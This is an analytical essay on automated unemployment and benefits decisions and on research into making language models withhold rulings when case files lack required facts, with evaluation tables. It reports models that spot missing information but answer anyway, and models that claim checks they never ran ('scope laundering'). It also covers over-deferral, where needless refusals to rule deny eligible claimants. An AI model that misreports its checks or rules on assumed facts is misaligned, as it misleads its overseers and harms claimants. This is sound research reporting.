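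Human decision-makers have a poor record. In 2023, nearly half of food assistance denials in the United States were improper or came without adequate notice, according to figures that Ho and colleagues cite. In the year to September 2016, Michigan's administrative law judges reversed or changed 41 percent of the agency decisions that reached them. The Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* describes income apportionment, a practice of the country's benefits agency that resembled Robodebt. When a review left it unclear exactly when someone had earned their income, the agency divided the money across the days of two or more payment fortnights, in situations where the law did not permit this.

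One reply is that a program makes the same assumption every time, while people guess in different ways. If fifty adjudicators each make an assumption about a fact missing from the same kind of file, some will assume the opposite of others, and the disagreement may prompt someone to look for the fact. This reply is weaker where an agency has taught all its staff the same shortcut, as with income apportionment.

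A better reply, I think the Michigan record suggests, concerns reluctance.

Before MiDAS, staff hesitated to call someone a fraud because they thought the penalty was too harsh. The consultant saw their hesitation as a fault to correct, but it also protected claimants whose files did not show what they had intended. Software does not hold back in such cases unless someone programs it to.

None of this shows that an automated system must do worse than the staff it assists. Amy Perez, who led unemployment modernization at the US Department of Labor, has argued that agencies should deploy AI tools only after establishing that the tools are at least as good as a human. To be informative about premature determinations, that comparison would have to include incomplete files.

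### Telling the rulings apart

Sadi and colleagues found that models rarely state the assumptions behind their answers, which is part of the evidence for the second premise. Another example comes from Michigan, where the agency itself could not tell how it had reached a decision. Kristen Mendyk had moved house and, by her account, never received the questionnaires. The agency made three fraud findings against her. When she sued, its designated witness reviewed the file and concluded that an examiner had made them. But the court noticed that each change of status was marked "batch," the system's label for an automatic step. The changes had happened within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

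Her case also shows why outcomes are a poor guide to whether a finding had enough information behind it. Mendyk conceded that she had reported her wages incorrectly but said it was a mistake. She later signed a consent judgment admitting fraud and agreeing to pay $6,793.70, far less than the $32,748 the agency had once demanded. Someone who checked only the final result would count the original fraud finding as correct, although the software had no information about her intent when it made that finding.

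A ruling made without the required facts can look normal to anyone who does not compare the file with the list of requirements, and routine processing seldom includes that step. A competent reader can spot a missing fact. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, for example, repeatedly rejected averaged income as a basis for a debt. But the tribunal saw only the cases that people brought to it, and the government kept the debt program running despite its decisions.

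### Appeals

Michigan claimants could request a redetermination from the agency, go to an administrative law judge, ask that judge for a rehearing, appeal to a state commission, and finally go to court. A federal appeals court relied on these protections in its 2023 decision in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (FindLaw). The four remaining plaintiffs had all received some kind of notice, and months or years passed before they lost any money. The court held that two agency supervisors were immune from the suit because the plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

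That is the strongest argument for appeals as a safeguard, but the court expressly left open whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional, and it had no reason to consider how many errors the appeals caught. The state's own figures suggest they caught few. Appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period, while the state later reversed about 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed.

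MiDAS's process helps explain the gap. It found fraud when people did not answer a message, then sent them another message telling them how to appeal. Anyone who had moved or stopped checking an old account was likely to miss both. An interviewee in WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* described people who took more than a year to find out what had happened and then had to fight the agency to reopen their cases. Some of the fault lay with claimants, who had a duty to keep their addresses current and read their mail, but a missed letter is weak evidence of fraud.

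Protesting promptly did not always help. Bauserman received notices in December 2014 that he owed $19,910, and he protested online within the deadline. The hearing office sent the matter back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. In September the agency reviewed what he had submitted, found that he had been eligible all along, and declared its earlier rulings void. It returned the money. The hearing system was badly overloaded at the time, with a backlog of appeals that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), although the backlog had begun to grow before MiDAS launched.

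In an ordinary benefits claim, delay harms the claimant even when the appeal succeeds. A worker who wins after four months has spent that time without the income that unemployment insurance is meant to replace.

### A person signs off

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestion, is the usual reason for doubting that a human signature solves the problem. Afane and colleagues discuss it alongside the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, in which people dismiss advice that would have helped them. They did not test how adjudicators respond to either kind of output, so their study supports the fourth premise only indirectly.

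In Michigan's final review, the state reversed 85 percent of the findings that the computer made alone and 44 percent of those that also went to an investigator. One could cite this rough comparison in favor of human review, since the rate fell by almost half, but many findings were still reversed even with an investigator involved.

Neither reading separates the effect of automation bias from other explanations. The state did not assign cases to investigators at random, so those files may already have contained stronger evidence. Staff also had to follow the same logic trees as the software, which required a finding of fraud when a claimant did not reply. An examiner who made that finding was following agency instructions, whether or not they trusted the software. A proper test would give all adjudicators the same incomplete files, show a confident recommendation to a randomly chosen half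 of the adjudicators, and compare how often each group asked for the missing fact.

The design of a review can also discourage disagreement, even when the reviewer is unbiased. Michigan's consultant had recommended that an examiner check each decision the computer proposed. An examiner who agreed could issue the decision, but one who disagreed would have to send the case to a manager for approval, so agreeing would be easier when there was a large backlog.

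Nevada planned something similar for unemployment appeals, but with a language model. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describes a $1 million contract under which Google's system would read the hearing transcript and the documents, then recommend that the state approve, deny or modify the claim. A referee, the official who decides the appeal, would sign the recommendation or revise it. If the referee revised it, the department would investigate the discrepancy. These investigations could help find the model's errors, but they would also create extra work whenever a referee disagreed with the model.

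State officials expected the time needed to write a decision to fall from several hours to five minutes in some cases. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, objected that saving that much time requires a cursory review. Shah may be too pessimistic, since much of the saving could come from faster drafting, and a referee who conducted the hearing already knows the evidence. But five minutes is not enough to reread a transcript and check it against each requirement.

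Other agencies have given AI less influence over the outcome. New Hampshire has tested an assistant that collects fuller information when a person first files a claim. Colorado has piloted tools to support its adjudicators, including one that drafts fact-finding questions. By contrast, Ho and colleagues quote a state agency's claim that its system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules and cleared a huge backlog within a month. They found little rigorous evaluation of such tools. Federal rules reserve benefits determinations for civil servants but do not make clear how much of the work software may do before one signs.

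The stage at which an agency uses the tool also matters. An appeal hearing often brings out facts that the agency never had, so a model that reads the transcript should encounter fewer gaps than one that reads a new claim. But the hearing is also close to the last chance to correct the facts. In Nevada, a court that reviews the decision cannot substitute its own view of the facts for the referee's. If the model assumes a missing fact and the referee signs the decision, the claimant may have no way to get that fact reconsidered.

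## How a system can be made to check the facts first

An official can catch an assumed fact by comparing the file with the law's requirements, and software can do the same before it drafts a ruling. Afane and colleagues built a system that does this, called SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists). It divides a determination among several calls to a language model, each of which receives its own instructions and the results of the earlier calls. The last call writes the ruling. The paper refers to three of the calls as "agents." In the main experiments, all of them ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extra training.

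### The pay cut, step by step

In the pay-cut case, an employer permanently lowered a worker's pay from $35 to $25 an hour, and the worker quit within a week. The results at each step below are illustrations based on SPEC's published rules, not output from the system.

A planning call writes instructions suited to the question, in this case for a quit over reduced pay. A search then retrieves the relevant passages from the statutes, the case law and the agency's guide. SPEC returns whole passages in their exact wording, whereas many retrieval systems return short fragments that can separate one condition from the next. In this case, a fragment containing only the condition about an unreasonable cut would omit the condition about the worker's objection.

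Agent 1 turns the passages into a checklist of the elements the statute requires, the considerations in the guide, and the principles courts have established. It does not assess any facts.

Agent 2 compares the checklist with the file. It marks an item "satisfied" only if it can quote the words in the file that satisfy it. Otherwise the item is "unaddressed," even if the file contains part of the information. An unaddressed item is a critical gap if a statute or court ruling requires it, or if the outcome depends on it.

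| Checklist item | Mark | Critical gap? |
|---|---|---|
| The cut was unreasonable | Unaddressed (the file gives the size of the cut but not the factors below) | Yes |
| The worker objected and did not accept the new rate | Unaddressed | Yes |
| Whether the employer cut everyone in the same class of work | Unaddressed | Yes |
| Whether similar workers accepted the cut | Unaddressed | Yes |
| The employer's financial condition | Unaddressed ("budget constraints" is only a label) | Yes |
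| Economic conditions | Unaddressed | Yes, though an adjudicator can look them up |
| Whether the employer had guaranteed any lost overtime or shift pay | Unaddressed | No, because the worker lost neither |

Agent 3 supervises Agent 2 and can overturn its marks. It changes "satisfied" to "unaddressed" if the quoted fact does not meet the legal standard. For each unaddressed item, it checks whether the stated facts reasonably imply the missing one and whether the gap would change the outcome. If no critical gap remains, the system writes a determination. Otherwise, it answers "inconclusive" and lists the missing facts.

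The supervisor's power to infer facts could change the result here. Agent 3 might treat quitting within a week as an objection and a 29 percent cut as unreasonable regardless of what the coworkers earned. That would fill both gaps, and the system would find the worker eligible. It might equally follow another of SPEC's rules, that facts nobody has stated remain unknown, and return "inconclusive." Models produce presumptuous rulings by filling in plausible facts, and SPEC leaves a language model to decide when an inference is reasonable.

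### Completeness and truth

SPEC treats a statement in the file as established unless another statement contradicts it. If nobody has stated a fact, the system may not assume it in either party's favor. A direct conflict over a decisive fact counts as a gap.

Narrower rules cover statements that sound informative but establish little. A finding about how serious conduct was requires facts about its frequency, extent and intent, and a comparison requires actual numbers. A mention of a contract in a file does not show that anyone broke it.

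The rule on uncontradicted statements is necessary because a system that required proof of every assertion would never find a file complete. But under this rule, SPEC tests whether the file is complete, not whether its statements are true. For example, an employer's form might state that the worker accepted the new rate in a meeting, when nobody has asked the worker about it. If nothing in the file contradicts the employer, SPEC may treat the point as settled and rule against the worker. A careful adjudicator would notice that only one side had given an account. An agency could add a rule that a decisive statement from one party stays open until the other has had a chance to answer it, but SPEC's published principles don't include one.

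### A requirement missing from the list

Every later step depends on the checklist. If the search does not find the 1986 supermarket ruling on notice of poor performance, Agent 1 cannot list it, and Agent 2 never checks whether the employer gave notice. Agent 3 reviews the checklist as well as the marks, so it might catch an item that Agent 1 dropped from a retrieved passage, but it cannot detect a passage that the search never returned. The system would then report to the adjudicator that no gaps remain.

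Formal logic does not solve this. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a language model writes eligibility rules in a restricted language, and a solver evaluates them. Each legal route to eligibility is a separate branch, so a person with a valid medical exemption qualifies even after failing the ordinary test. The design guarantees that the solver applies the rules correctly, but the model may write rules that don't match the legislation.

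The checklist also depends on the quality of the agency's guide, and Colorado's is not public. Afane and colleagues released their code, their prompts and all 250 test questions, but anyone who runs the system has to supply the legal documents. Outsiders therefore cannot reproduce the results exactly or compare Agent 1's checklists with the guide.

### What SPEC achieved

SPEC was correct on 89 percent of complete cases and 89 percent of incomplete ones. Without the procedure, the same model was correct on 84 percent of the complete cases and 8 percent of the incomplete ones. SPEC's accuracy ranged from 83 to 100 percent depending on how many facts were missing.

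On complete files, SPEC was right about 93 percent of eligible workers and 90 percent of ineligible ones. The four ordinary systems had scored 75 to 91 percent on eligible workers and 90 to 96 percent on ineligible ones. SPEC was therefore better than the others at recognizing valid claims when files were complete, but no better at recognizing invalid ones.

An 11 percent failure rate still means about 15 premature rulings among the 139 incomplete cases in the study's error analysis. The 89 percent also does not measure how often SPEC named the right missing facts, because the scoring did not check this.

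The test suited the method in two ways. First, the researchers made incomplete cases by deleting facts from complete ones, which leaves clear gaps that a checklist is good at finding. Second, they wrote both the cases and SPEC's rules, including the rule that a missing statutory factor counts as a gap. The ordinary systems were not given this rule in the baseline test. The rule explains only part of the improvement, however, since Sonnet 4.5 deferred on just 44 percent of incomplete cases when a longer prompt included the same principles.

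To find out which parts of SPEC mattered, Afane and colleagues removed or merged them one at a time.

| Version | Correct on complete cases | Correct on incomplete cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full SPEC | 89% | 89% |
| Fixed prompts, the same for every case | 86% | 83% |
| One agent doing all three jobs | 83% | 75% |
| No separate agent to extract requirements | 85% | 73% |
| No separate supervisor | 85% | 70% |

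The paper's results support keeping three agents, but they do not show which one matters most. The paper concludes that the supervisor contributes most to finding gaps, which is plausible because a model that reviews its own marks in the same pass may repeat its mistakes. But the difference between 70 and 73 percent is only about four cases. The version with one agent also had no separate supervisor, and it did better than both versions with two.

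A single agent could be a cheaper option. When it had to extract the requirements, check them and review its own work, it reached 75 percent, compared with 44 percent from the longer prompt alone. Much of the benefit may come from making the model write out the list of requirements. An agency worried about the cost of several model calls per claim could start with the single agent, although it would have to accept about 20 more premature rulings on these 139 cases than with the full system.

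Models still behaved differently with SPEC. The researchers also tested it on GPT 5.2, GPT 4.1, Gemini 3, Gemini 2.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3 tended to rule rather than defer, which helped on complete cases but made it less reliable at noticing missing facts. GPT 5.2 deferred readily, including on some complete cases. The balanced result of 89 and 89 percent is for Sonnet 4.5, so an agency that switches models would have to test the system again.

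### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

Having a model look for missing facts may not be enough, because it may not act on what it finds. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do. In one of the test questions, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices herself, and the model has to work out how many slices are left. This is impossible without knowing how many slices the pizza had. A model may note this in its reasoning, then assume a typical number and give a definite answer.

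The study gave models questions with missing information and measured how often their reasoning identified the problem and how often their final answer abstained. Qwen3, an open reasoning model, identified the problem 52.9 percent of the time but abstained only 21.1 percent of the time. A DeepSeek model identified it 45.3 percent of the time and abstained 18.6 percent of the time. Both models still answered more than half of the questions where their reasoning had identified the problem.

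Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for abstaining when it should and answering correctly when it can, narrowed the difference without closing it. After this training, Qwen3 detected 77.8 percent of the gaps and abstained on 63.6 percent of the questions. (The paper's main results table gives 69.4 percent for detection, which would make the remaining difference about 6 points instead of 14.)

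Tsvilodub and colleagues found the same fault in other reasoning models. Those models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, but then carried on. In one kind of failure, a model estimated a typical number of students for a campus and used it in its calculations.

A model can report a check that it never carried out. In their contract-clause tests, Wang and colleagues also asked the language models to run the formal solver themselves. The models sometimes reported that a clause settled the question when actually running the solver on the translated text showed that it was open. The researchers call this "scope laundering." Its rate ranged from 15.3 percent for an open GPT model to 52.5 percent for Qwen. Excluding invalid inputs, Qwen's rate was 28.6 percent. A model's statement that "all requirements have been checked" is therefore weak evidence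 that it checked anything.

For these reasons, the result of the check has to control what the system does next. In SPEC, the determination step cannot run until the three agents have finished, and if they find a critical gap, SPEC marks the case "inconclusive" instead. This prevents the model from noting a critical gap and ruling anyway, but Agent 3 can still wrongly decide that a gap is unimportant.

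### Training a model to judge first

Gu and colleagues built the same order into the model itself with a method called Judge-Then-Solve. Before solving a problem, the model must write a short verdict in three parts. In the "Contextual Audit," it states what is given and what is being asked for. In the "Integrity Check," it looks for missing information. It then concludes either "ANSWERABLE" or "UNANSWERABLE." After "UNANSWERABLE," the model must stop reasoning and explain what is missing, which in the pizza example is the total number of slices.

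The researchers first trained the models on 1,091 examples of this format and then used reinforcement learning with four rewards:

- **Format:** 1 point if the response has the required structure.
- **Consistency:** 1 point if the final response matches the verdict.
- **Task:** 1 point for abstaining when information is missing or for answering an answerable question correctly, 0 for a wrong or unsupported answer, and −1 for abstaining on an answerable question. This part counts only if the format and consistency are right.
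- **Length:** up to 0.1 points either way, and only after a failure. It favors shorter responses when the model should have abstained and longer ones when it failed an answerable question.

Leaving out the small length term, a well-formed and consistent response earns the following totals.

| | Model abstains | Model answers correctly | Model gives a wrong or unsupported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
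| Information missing | 3 | – | 2 |
| Information sufficient | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A response that gives the verdict "UNANSWERABLE" but then answers the question gets at most 1 point, for its format. This penalizes systems that recognize facts are missing but answer anyway.

The totals also determine how likely it must be that information is missing before the model should abstain. Let q be the probability that information is missing, and suppose the model always answers correctly when nothing is missing. Abstaining earns 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q points on average, and answering earns 2q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − q. Abstaining is better only if q is greater than 2/3. If a needless abstention scored 0 on the task instead of −1, the threshold would fall to 1/2. The choice of scores is therefore a policy decision about how much worse a needless deferral is than an unsupported ruling, and a benefits agency might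 well choose differently.

The next table compares the original models with three ways of improving them. "Prompt" means an instruction to verify the information before answering, with no training.

| Model | Version | Gap detected | Abstained | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek | Prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek | Ordinary training | 64.7% | 52.7% | 90.3% |
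| DeepSeek | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3 | Original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3 | Prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3 | Ordinary training | 69.4% or 77.8% | 63.6% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3 | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

Once a model trained with Judge-Then-Solve had detected a gap, it abstained more than 99 percent of the time, as the format requires after an "UNANSWERABLE" verdict. The detection rate is more informative. It rose sharply for DeepSeek, but Qwen3 still missed 27 percent of the gaps, about as many as with the prompt alone, so requiring a model to abstain when it detects a gap does not necessarily improve detection.

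The method lowered both models' accuracy on answerable questions, by 5.0 points for DeepSeek and 4.1 for Qwen3. After training on the warm-up examples alone, Qwen3 had declined to answer too often, answering only 76.8 percent of these questions, but reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss. The training material was mainly mathematical, and the researchers ran each training configuration once. The tests included history and medical questions, but no legal files.

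Tsvilodub and colleagues addressed the same fault without a fixed verdict. If a model's reasoning has n sentences and first identifies missing information in sentence k, their reward subtracts half of (n − k)/n. A model that identifies the gap in sentence 10 loses 0.375 points if it stops at sentence 40, but only about 0.08 if it stops at sentence 12. A model could also reduce the penalty by identifying the gap later, but the three smaller models identified it at about the same point as before, and the largest identified it earlier.

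### Asking until a decision is possible

People can also write the requirements by hand as formal rules, instead of relying on a language model to list them. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which advises European police agencies on whether they may share or process personal data. One of its rules comes from Article 10 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which covers sensitive data such as health records. Processing such data must be strictly necessary and have safeguards for the person's rights. It must also be authorized by law, protect someone's vital interests, or involve data the person has made public.

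For each article, one rule determines whether the article applies to the situation, and another determines whether the situation meets the article's conditions. The result can be "decided," for example as a permission or a prohibition, or "undecided." If at least one article applies but the situation doesn't meet the conditions of any, the system looks for the unmet conditions, asks the user for more information, and runs again. If the user has none to add, the case stays undecided.

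The simpler version of the search stops at the first unmet condition. A user who supplies the missing fact may find on the next run that another is missing. The improved version sets each unmet condition aside, checks the rest of the rule and requests all the missing facts at once. In a benefits office, that could save weeks of correspondence.

Handwritten rules give the same checklist every time, and a lawyer can inspect them before the system handles any cases. But writing them takes work, and so far the researchers have run only proof-of-concept tests. Their design also relies on legislation and leaves out case law, so a Colorado version built the same way would include the four statutory factors for pay cuts but not the court's ruling on notice of poor performance.

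Asking users to adjust their input creates another risk, because the system requests the conditions that would satisfy a rule and so shows an officer who wants permission what to enter. The system also treats a false condition much like one that nobody has entered.

The published rules for Article 10 suggest that some missing facts would never lead to a question. Because the article allows processing "only" under its conditions, the researchers added a default rule that prohibits it unless the permission applies. If an officer leaves the necessity field blank, the permission fails and the default remains. The paper's algorithm then returns a prohibition, which it treats as a decided result. This default protects the person concerned when police process data, but in a benefits system the same design would deny a claim because a form was incomplete, repeating the closed-world error.

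### Checking that the gap is real

A system that looks for missing facts may report a fact as missing when the text contains it. *Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2026) proposes a method called Identify-then-Verify to catch such false alarms in general question answering. A small language model states five times what information is missing, and the system selects the statement closest in meaning to the other four. A stronger model then searches the original text for that information. If the model finds it, the system treats the text as sufficient.

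The repetition is there because single answers are unstable. One question asks how much the band Metallica earned from its 2004 tour, and the passage attributes a rise in its 2004 earnings, to $43.1 million, to the tour. In one run the model called the passage sufficient, and in another it objected that the figure might include other income. (The objection is a fair one, though the answer key disagrees.)

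On questions about BBC news articles, the method judged sufficiency correctly 78.8 percent of the time, compared with 66.9 percent for the better of two simpler methods. The second step corrected up to 37 percent of the errors left by the first. But on FaithEval, which requires the text to state the answer explicitly, the method was only 57.6 percent accurate, while a model asked directly whether the text was sufficient reached 78.1 percent. Jain and Garimella then told the verifying model to reject inferences, and the method's accuracy rose to 90.2 percent.

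One FaithEval question asks what teachers are at high risk for. The passage lists occupational stress among the hazards they face. The original method accepted this as an answer, but the passage is marked insufficient in the answer key because a sentence about burnout was deleted to make the test. Both positions are reasonable. The right setting depends on how much inference the user wants to allow, and someone has to choose it by hand.

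The method would need changes before it could be used to withhold legal rulings when required facts are missing. It has no list of legal requirements, so it can find only the gaps the model happens to identify. Choosing the most typical of five statements may also discard the important one. In the pay-cut case, four runs might mention the coworkers' pay and only one the worker's objection. The second step also confirms that a fact is absent without checking whether it matters. If a worker quit out of boredom, the method could correctly confirm that the file shows no attempt to fix the problem, then withhold a ruling even though the missing information could not change the outcome.

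## The cost of deferring too often

Over-deferral is withholding a ruling when the file already has enough facts to decide the case. It is the opposite mistake to ruling before the required facts are in. An eligible worker goes without income while somebody answers a question that cannot change the result, and the official who handles the reply has less time for other claimants who need it.

Itai and colleagues measure each mistake separately. Applied to legal files, their abstention rate is the share of incomplete cases on which a system defers, and their over-abstention rate is the share of complete cases on which it defers. A system that always rules scores 0 percent on both, and one that always answers "inconclusive" scores 100 percent on both. Each gets the best possible score on one measure without reading the file, so a good score on one means little without a good score on the other.

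### Why reducing one error tends to raise the other

Suppose a system rates each file from 0 to 10 for how likely it is that something is missing, and defers the ruling when the rating is above a cutoff. A complete file with odd wording might get a 6, while an incomplete one that reads smoothly gets a 4. With the cutoff at 7, the system rules on both. With the cutoff at 3, it defers both. No cutoff handles both files correctly, so the system needs better ratings.

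A longer checklist catches gaps that a shorter one would miss, but it also stops more complete files, because each item is another chance for error. If a model wrongly marks a satisfied requirement as open 3 percent of the time, independently for each item, a complete file with four requirements has an 11 percent chance of at least one false gap. With ten requirements, the chance is 26 percent (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

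Models differ in whether they defer too often or too rarely. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* cites work by Joren and colleagues in which small models abstained or made mistakes even when the retrieved text was sufficient, while large models answered when it was insufficient. In Demir's test of missing holdings, the most cautious model also rejected about a quarter of the correct holdings.

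### Stronger prompts on the Colorado cases

Afane and colleagues gave three of their models a longer prompt with instructions to check every statutory requirement, deadline and threshold, to apply the relevant case law, and, when critical information was absent, to answer "Inconclusive" and list the missing facts.

| Model | Complete cases, short prompt | Complete cases, longer prompt | Incomplete cases, short prompt | Incomplete cases, longer prompt |
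|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 90% | 8% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 88% | 15% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 68% | 30% | 90% |

The longer prompt changed GPT 5.2 the most. It prevented about 83 premature rulings on the study's 139 incomplete cases, but led to about 19 fewer correct answers on the 111 complete ones. Many agencies would accept that tradeoff, but their tool would fail on almost a third of complete files.

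The study does not report how many of the failures on complete cases were wrong rulings and how many were needless deferrals, so GPT 5.2's over-deferral rate is unknown. The 17-point drop is the best available indication of how much over-deferral the longer prompt caused.

Sonnet 4.5 improved on both complete and incomplete files, so the trade-off does not always occur. The longer prompt included advice on how to adjudicate as well as a warning to be careful, and the advice may have helped with complete files. Sonnet still ruled on more than half of the incomplete files.

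The researchers also tried five established prompting methods on GPT 5.2, using the longer prompt as a template. In Chain-of-Thought, the model writes out intermediate steps. In Tree-of-Thoughts, it explores several lines of reasoning. In Self-Consistency, it makes several attempts, which are checked for agreement. In Reflexion, it criticizes and revises its own answer, and in Multi-Agent Debate, several copies of the model argue. They then ran each method again with added instructions to identify gaps.

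| Method | Complete | Incomplete | Complete, with gap instructions | Incomplete, with gap instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Thought | 87% | 57% | 74% | 87% |
| Tree-of-Thoughts | 81% | 64% | 53% | 96% |
| Self-Consistency | 85% | 58% | 72% | 84% |
| Reflexion | 84% | 56% | 50% | 91% |
| Multi-Agent Debate | 76% | 49% | 50% | 87% |

Without the gap instructions, all five methods got only 49 to 64 percent of incomplete cases right, compared with 90 percent for the longer prompt alone. The paper does not discuss this drop. Perhaps the extra reasoning gave GPT 5.2 more opportunity to fill in the missing facts itself, as seems to happen with reasoning models in other tests. Adding the gap instructions made it defer more often, and with Tree-of-Thoughts it deferred so often that it got barely half of the complete cases right.

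Some of these methods are worse than others whatever an agency's priorities. For example, Multi-Agent Debate with gap instructions scored lower than the plain longer prompt on both kinds of case.

SPEC, the checklist system, scored 89 percent on both kinds of case. Afane and colleagues call this a "near-Pareto improvement," meaning better in one respect and hardly worse in any other. A few other methods beat it on one kind of case, but none came close on both. The comparison mixes the effect of the method with that of the model, since SPEC ran on Sonnet 4.5 and the five prompting methods ran on GPT 5.2, which withheld rulings on complete cases more often even with SPEC.

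### Choosing which requirements to check

In the longer prompt, Afane and colleagues also told the models to presume that the claimant was able to work, available and sufficiently paid when a file had no information on these points. They explain that adjudicators check these points in every type of case and that the study was about other questions.

Without this instruction, a model that applied the law carefully could have deferred on almost any file that did not mention the claimant's past wages. Under the answer key, this would be over-deferral. But the law, read literally, makes past wages a condition of eligibility, so deferring would be reasonable. Whether a deferral is needless therefore depends on which requirements someone has decided the system should check.

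Presuming sufficient wages is sensible if another part of the agency has already looked at the payroll records, but presuming availability for work is riskier. Suppose a worker quits to look after a sick parent and does not mention which hours she could now work. Her availability may be the hardest question in the case, but under the prompt's instruction the system would presume it because the file has no information about it. An agency that uses such presumptions should record, for each one, who checks the requirement instead.

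### How the share of incomplete cases changes the ranking

A system's overall accuracy depends on the mix of files it receives. If p is the share that are incomplete, then

accuracy = (1 − p) × score on complete cases + p × score on incomplete cases

In the Colorado test, p was 0.56. Afane and colleagues cite a study in which adjudicators sought more facts in 87 percent of claims, and infer from it that SPEC's advantage over other methods is probably even greater in practice. The last two columns below use the formula to test this inference, applying the study's scores to 1,000 claims, of which 870 are incomplete.

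| System | Accuracy at p = 0.56 | Accuracy at p = 0.87 | Premature rulings per 1,000 claims | Failures on complete files per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2, short prompt | 0.54 | 0.37 | 609 | 20 |
| GPT 5.2, longer prompt | 0.80 | 0.87 | 87 | 42 |
| Tree-of-Thoughts with gap instructions | 0.77 | 0.90 | 35 | 61 |
| SPEC | 0.89 | 0.89 | 96 | 14 |
| Always "inconclusive" | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0 | 130 |

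SPEC scores 0.89 on both complete and incomplete cases, so its accuracy is the same for any mix of the two. As the share of incomplete cases, p, rises, SPEC's lead grows over any rival that does better on complete cases than on incomplete ones, and shrinks over any rival that does better on incomplete cases. The remark holds for all four systems with the short prompt. SPEC's lead over GPT 5.2, for example, grows from 35 points to 52. With the longer prompt, it also holds for Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.

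It is wrong about the cautious prompts. SPEC's lead over GPT 5.2 with the longer prompt falls from 9 points to 2, and Tree-of-Thoughts with gap instructions overtakes SPEC once p passes about 0.84. (With only 139 incomplete test cases, a one-point difference at p = 0.87 could easily be chance.)

That result doesn't justify buying the Tree-of-Thoughts system, because overall accuracy is a poor guide when most files are incomplete. At p = 0.87, a system that always answers "inconclusive" is as accurate as GPT 5.2 with the longer prompt, but it would never award anyone a payment.

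The mix also changes after the agency asks its questions, because most files that come back with replies should now be complete. If 20 percent of the returned files still lacked a necessary fact (an invented figure), SPEC would again score 0.89, while GPT 5.2 with the longer prompt would score 0.72, Tree-of-Thoughts 0.62 and the rubber stamp 0.20. An over-cautious system scores well on the first pass but then sends more questions to people who have already answered everything.

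### Weighing a question against a delay

Some deferrals are worth more than others. One simple rule compares the expected loss from ruling now with the cost of waiting. Let q be the chance that the missing fact would change the outcome, L the loss from a wrong ruling, and D the cost of delay. The agency should defer if

q × L > D

The numbers in this example are invented. In the pay-cut case, suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the worker's answer about whether they objected to the new rate would reverse the ruling. A wrong ruling costs $3,000, counting the misdirected money and the appeal. Asking costs $200, counting the official's time and the harm to the worker from waiting. The expected loss from ruling now is 0.3 × $3,000 = $900, which is more than the cost of asking, so the agency should ask.

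For a layoff that both sides confirm, the chance that another question would change the result might be 2 percent. The expected loss from ruling without asking is then $60, so the agency should rule. With these costs, the break-even chance is about 6.7 percent.

If a wrongful denial causes a greater loss than an overpayment, the agency should be more willing to defer when it is about to deny. The rule assumes that somebody will answer the question, since a delay that brings no reply costs money and gains nothing.

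The all-completions test, which defers whenever a possible fact could change the outcome, is the special case of the cost rule in which delay does no harm. Under the cost rule too, a fact that cannot change the outcome is never worth asking about, because q is then zero.

Under this kind of rule, a system answers only if its chance of being correct exceeds a threshold set by the costs. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces such rules to work by Chow in 1970. In the invented example, the threshold is 1 − 200/3,000, or about 93 percent. An agency might hope to put that number in the prompt and have the model apply it.

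Moon's results suggest that this would not work, at least with small models. Moon asked 12 versions of four open models trivia questions and stated a threshold in the prompt. At a threshold of 75 percent, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent changed the rate by less than one percentage point, and in the wrong direction. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave the probability that their answer was correct.

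Naming the option to abstain had a large effect, while the stated penalty for an error had almost none. A similar effect may explain part of GPT 5.2's jump from 30 to 90 percent on the incomplete Colorado cases, since the longer prompt introduced "Inconclusive" as a possible answer. Moon's models were much smaller, though, and they lacked knowledge of trivia rather than facts from a case file. Larger models in the study by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75 and 90 percent they still scored worse than if they had always abstained.

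Ordinary code can apply the threshold instead, by comparing it with an estimate of the model's confidence. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends this approach partly because one model can then serve users with different tolerances for error. But the estimate has to suit the cases it is used on. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, the result at a 75 percent threshold was worse than adding the "I abstain" line. An agency that set its cutoff using cases where workers quit could not assume that it would work for dismissals. The agency would also need to estimate how likely the missing fact is to matter, and a model's confidence in its answer may be a poor substitute for that estimate.

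### A duty or a trade-off?

Afane and colleagues object to treating deferral purely as a matter of costs. They argue that it is "a procedural requirement" in legal adjudication, where an official who has insufficient evidence has to find more.

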